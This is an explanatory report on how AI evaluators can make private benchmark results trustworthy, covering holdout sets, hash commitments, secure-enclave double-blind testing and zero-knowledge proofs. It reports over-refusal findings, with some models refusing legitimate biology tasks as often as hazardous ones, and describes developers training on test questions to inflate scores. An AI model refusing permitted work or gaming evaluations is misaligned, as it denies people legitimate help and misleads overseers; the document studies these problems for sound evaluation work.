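Even if a release leaks nothing, readers still depend on the evaluator. If a report on Quiz-6 gives only Birch's score of 67%, readers can't confirm that the six questions were reasonable, or that the evaluator tested Birch, marked the answers correctly and reported every run. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to give enough information for people to understand and trust a result. An evaluator can show private questions to a few outsiders, or use hashes, special hardware or mathematical proofs to make some kinds of cheating detectable.

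### Showing the questions to approved readers

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological work without also refusing legitimate research. The benchmark has 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published studies and 46 "Red-Team" tasks that conceal a hazard. Anyone can download one task of each kind, with its prompt and descriptive labels. Access to the full set of 107 is restricted.

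The public pair shows what each kind of task looks like, but it can't support the main finding. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks, and many combinations refused Routine tasks at least as often as Red-Team tasks. This looks like a fault in the safeguards only if the Routine tasks are as legitimate as the researchers believe, and anyone who doubts that would have to read the tasks to check.

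*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out three kinds of practical biology work. The paper prints the prompts for two of them and omits those for the third for safety. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* invites AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers who want to use the benchmark to get in touch, but does not state any conditions for approval.

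Readers without access have to trust those who have it. An approved reader is most credible when the evaluator did not choose them and they would not benefit from a favourable verdict. MLCommons' plan to keep evidence for authorised auditors also depends on the auditors being independent in this way. SecureBio's promise to say whether a redaction affects its conclusions helps, but readers still have to take SecureBio's word for it.

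Every approved copy could leak, and restricting access does not hide the prompts from the companies whose models are being tested. Wintermute and colleagues ran each task repeatedly, using models from four providers that all had filters able to block a request before the model answered. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey suggesting that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI through ordinary use of its models.

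### Holding some questions back

A private holdout set, like the one for FrontierMath, can reveal whether a developer trained on the questions it was allowed to see. The evaluator splits a pool of questions at random, shares one part and keeps the other private. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a similar split for that safety benchmark, with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test.

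*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which other researchers wrote a private set of problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the private set.

The two sets have to be large. Suppose Cedar gets 90% of 500 shared questions right and 80% of 500 hidden ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 questions in each set, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. The gap may also exist because the hidden questions are harder, especially if someone wrote them later. The evaluator can check this with an older model that finished training before either set existed, which should do equally well on both if they are equally hard.

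Readers must trust that the evaluator split the questions fairly and kept the holdout set secret. Even an honest evaluator exposes the holdout set when it tests models through their developers' interfaces. MLCommons therefore also keeps a reserve of AILuminate prompts that no model has processed.

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that private tests make independent checking harder. They propose publishing each question as the numbers a model stores after reading it. A model can generate an answer from those numbers, but ordinary training needs the text. Other developers would translate the numbers for use in their own models. But someone could load the numbers and tell the model to repeat what it had just read. The proposal also publishes the answers in plain text, which rules it out for a test of dangerous knowledge.

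### Sealing the evidence with a hash

An evaluator can prove that it hasn't changed a file without showing the file to the public. It first publishes a digest of the file, called a commitment, and later lets an auditor compare the file with the digest. Rajore and colleagues liken a commitment to a locked box, because nobody can see inside and the owner can't swap the contents after handing it over.

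1. **Before the test, seal the plan.** The evaluator puts the questions, answer key, marking rules and exact model version in one file. It adds a long random value, hashes everything together and publishes the digest.
2. **Run the test.**
3. **Seal the results.** The evaluator does the same with the responses and score table, using a new random value.
4. **Publish the summary.**
5. **Open the files for an auditor.** The auditor receives both files and both random values, recomputes the digests, and checks that the summary follows from the results.

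The evaluator needs to publish the digests somewhere it can't quietly edit or backdate them. It also needs to seal the plan before seeing the results, because otherwise it could drop awkward questions or loosen the marking, then seal the altered version.

Without the random value, someone could work out the file's contents from the digest. The Quiz-6 score table has 18 cells, each a 1 or a 0, and only 1,800 of the 262,144 possible tables fit the published scores of 83%, 67% and 50%. The computer that reversed the New York taxi codes could hash all 1,800 in a hundredth of a second and find the match. A long, secret random value prevents this, as it does with hashed identifiers. The evaluator has to keep that value safe, because the commitment can't be opened without it.

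If the evaluator commits to each question separately, it can open some and leave the rest sealed. Each commitment needs its own random value, or opening one would let the auditor test guesses about the others. Rajore and colleagues use this for spot checks. The owner commits to every question, the auditor picks 100 at random, and the owner opens those. If all 100 are good, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the benchmark is good, because a benchmark below that threshold would pass with a probability of at most about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The owner can't replace bad questions after seeing which ones the auditor picked, because it has already committed to them.

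This works better for large benchmarks than for small ones. In a set of 107 questions, the auditor would have to read about 60 to be equally confident. If the questions are dangerous, showing the auditor more than half of them is not much safer than showing all of them.

Data-NoMAD, a social science tool (Gordon, Samii and Su, 2025), lets outsiders check survey data without seeing all of it. It is designed to expose researchers who alter their data after collecting them. The tool fetches the responses directly from the survey platform, hashes each column separately and stores the hashes but not the data. The researcher can then delete names and addresses before publishing. Anyone can upload the published file, and the tool reports which columns are missing, new or different.

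In the paper's example, a researcher deletes the respondents' names and changes one man's favourite colour from green to brown. A reader would expect the tool to list the name column as removed, but it also lists the colour column as modified. It doesn't identify the altered cell.

An evaluator could use the same layout to withhold the question and response columns while letting readers verify the scores. Guessing would again be a problem, since a column of six right-or-wrong marks has only 64 possible versions. For this reason, Data-NoMAD adds random text to respondents' internet addresses before hashing them, and an evaluator should do the same with every column. The evaluator could then publish the random text for the score columns and keep the rest secret.

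A commitment can't show whether the data were manipulated before the evaluator sealed them. Gordon and colleagues consider this their biggest remaining weakness, because survey platforms let administrators permanently delete responses without leaving a record. In their invented survey of 100 people, two groups differ by a statistically insignificant 10 percentage points. Deleting seven inconvenient responses widens the gap to 19 points and makes it significant.

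An AI evaluator could likewise run a model ten times, delete nine runs and seal the tenth. This would be harder if the testing platform sent its records straight to an auditor, or if the number of runs were checked against the developer's logs. The evaluator could also seal several versions and later open only the most flattering one, so auditors should ask for a complete list of its commitments.

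### Running the test where neither side can look

Commitments don't stop the developer from seeing the prompts during the test. The evaluator could avoid that by running the model itself, but developers rarely hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One way around this is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so even the cloud company running the machine can't read it. The chip also produces a signed digest of the software inside, called an attestation, which lets both sides check what will happen to their data before they send any.

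On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let two outside organisations separately test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate's untouched reserve. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the two sides.

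Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model and the code that runs it, the evaluator gathers the prompts and its own code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for its attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test.
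5. Both upload their code and private material. They may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Software confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they have agreed on.

The general design can return aggregate scores alone, but AVERI had to see the responses to mark them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that only AVERI decrypted and graded its run. The public therefore still has to trust AVERI's marking. Trask and colleagues' technical report gives no scores, so it shows that the method can work but not how safe the model is.

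The pilot fell short of the full design in three ways. Gemini depends on Google's own software components, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI accepted this limitation. Outsiders also can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its public source code, because each build includes private signing keys. Finally, Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation.

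These gaps matter more because Google both ran the cloud and owned the model in the pilot. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together to defeat it, so the evaluators had to place some trust in the company they were hiding the prompts from. Running a future test on another company's cloud would separate those roles, but Google would then have to trust that company with the model's weights.

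Even so, the pilot went well beyond its forerunner. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried the approach in 2024 on the old GPT-2 model with five rows from a biology dataset, both of which were already public.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, citing a 2023 post on Nvidia's technical blog. They found legal agreements and code review more burdensome. The pilot used a single graphics processor, while the largest models would need many connected enclaves.

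Rajore and colleagues had already measured the overhead of several arrangements in 2024. Their TRUCE platform can run a test through the developer's interface, on the evaluator's computers, with a trusted third party or in an enclave. It also offers secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides exchange scrambled data and calculate the result together without seeing each other's input. The table gives their figures for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 5,153 language questions.

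| Arrangement | What the two sides must trust | Time per question | Total data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | The third party, with both the model and the questions | 0.0530 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Enclave | The hardware, and the software inside it | 0.0535 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Multi-party computation | The cryptography, and each other to follow the procedure | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 gigabytes |

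The enclave added about 1% to the running time. For BERT, a much smaller model, it added about 18%, though each question still took less than two milliseconds. Multi-party computation would have lengthened a test from under five minutes to nearly 18 hours and sent about 39 gigabytes for every question. Rajore and colleagues call this "tractable", but it would be a heavy burden for the far larger models that safety evaluators most want to test. The method also requires the developer to reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights.

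With spot checks, an evaluator could show an auditor one set of questions and test the model on another. An enclave can also prevent this if the evaluator has published a commitment to the questions, because it can check the uploaded questions against the commitment and run only those that match.

### Proving an answer without revealing it

Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs would one day confirm hashmark scores. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) sets out three standard requirements for these proofs. An honest prover can always convince an honest checker of a true statement, a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false one, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. The proofs used for AI tests are usually zk-SNARKs, which are quick to check and short enough to send as a single message.

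*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) uses these proofs for tests with public questions and private answers. A developer has its model solve the published problems, then submits a proof that each answer is correct. Anyone can check the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the organiser to mark the answers or report the scores. Nobody learns the answers, which keeps them out of later models' training data.

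The benchmark has two kinds of problem, both hard to solve but easy to check. One is Boolean satisfiability, which means finding true-or-false values that make a set of logical conditions hold. The other is the discrete logarithm. A small example is finding which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is the fourth power, because 3⁴ is 81, which is four seventeens plus 13. Real problems use numbers so large that trying every power is impractical.

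The proof only has to cover the final check, not the model's reasoning, so it takes little computation. Zhao and colleagues describe both making and checking the proofs as practical. Proving that a particular model produced an answer takes much more computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system that does this for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and describes the process as computationally intensive, especially on the ordinary processors the system used.

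The proof that takes less computation shows only that the developer has a correct answer. A person or a conventional solving program might have found it, so readers still have to trust the developer about where the answer came from.

Few questions about dangerous knowledge would suit this format. A calculation can't confirm that the Volga is Europe's longest river, so a proof would need an answer key. A developer could, in principle, prove that it has an answer matching the digest in a hashmark. That would expose a false claim of success, but the developer could still hide what its model knows. P4Bench also publishes its questions, which an evaluator of dangerous knowledge often can't do.

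South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, instead kept the model's weights private and the test public, and proved that the fixed weights achieved the stated score. This stops a developer from inventing a result or secretly using a different model, but it requires a proof of the model's calculations.

For either kind of proof, a programmer has to translate "this answer is correct" into a set of equations, and a mistake there can let a wrong answer pass. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) stresses that a valid proof shows only that the equations hold, not that they match what the user intended, and cites a review of 141 real vulnerabilities in such systems. Some schemes also need a trusted setup, a preparatory step that creates secret values, and anyone who kept those values could forge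 proofs.

### Poor questions and hazardous summaries

An auditor could open every commitment, check every attestation and verify every proof, and still approve a bad test. If the Quiz-6 key gave the Danube as Europe's longest river, an enclave working correctly would still mark "Volga" wrong. Rajore and colleagues suggest running quality checks under the same protection as the test, so the auditor learns only whether the questions passed. But someone has to define those checks first, and the researchers accept that their audits may miss problems.

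Some weaknesses in a test are visible only to people who know the questions. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested on ABC-Bench beat the median human expert. The tasks required people to write programs, although for some of them a biologist would more naturally have used a dedicated design tool or worked by hand. Liu and colleagues say this may have lowered the human scores. A biologist can notice this by reading the two published prompts, but no cryptographic check could have revealed it.

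These methods can't make a dangerous finding safe to publish either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their paper carries an attention hazard. They defend publishing it by saying that they left out the most sensitive prompt, that public literature already documents the capabilities they tested, and that developers need such tests. The second reason is weaker for the task whose prompt they left out, because they say elsewhere in the paper that no published protocol for it exists. The paper still names that task's subject and reports each model's score and refusal rate.

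SecureBio now posts all its model scores, including those from ABC-Bench, on a public dashboard. Commitments, enclaves or proofs could make these scores more trustworthy for regulators and developers, but would also make the scores a more reliable guide for someone choosing a model to misuse.
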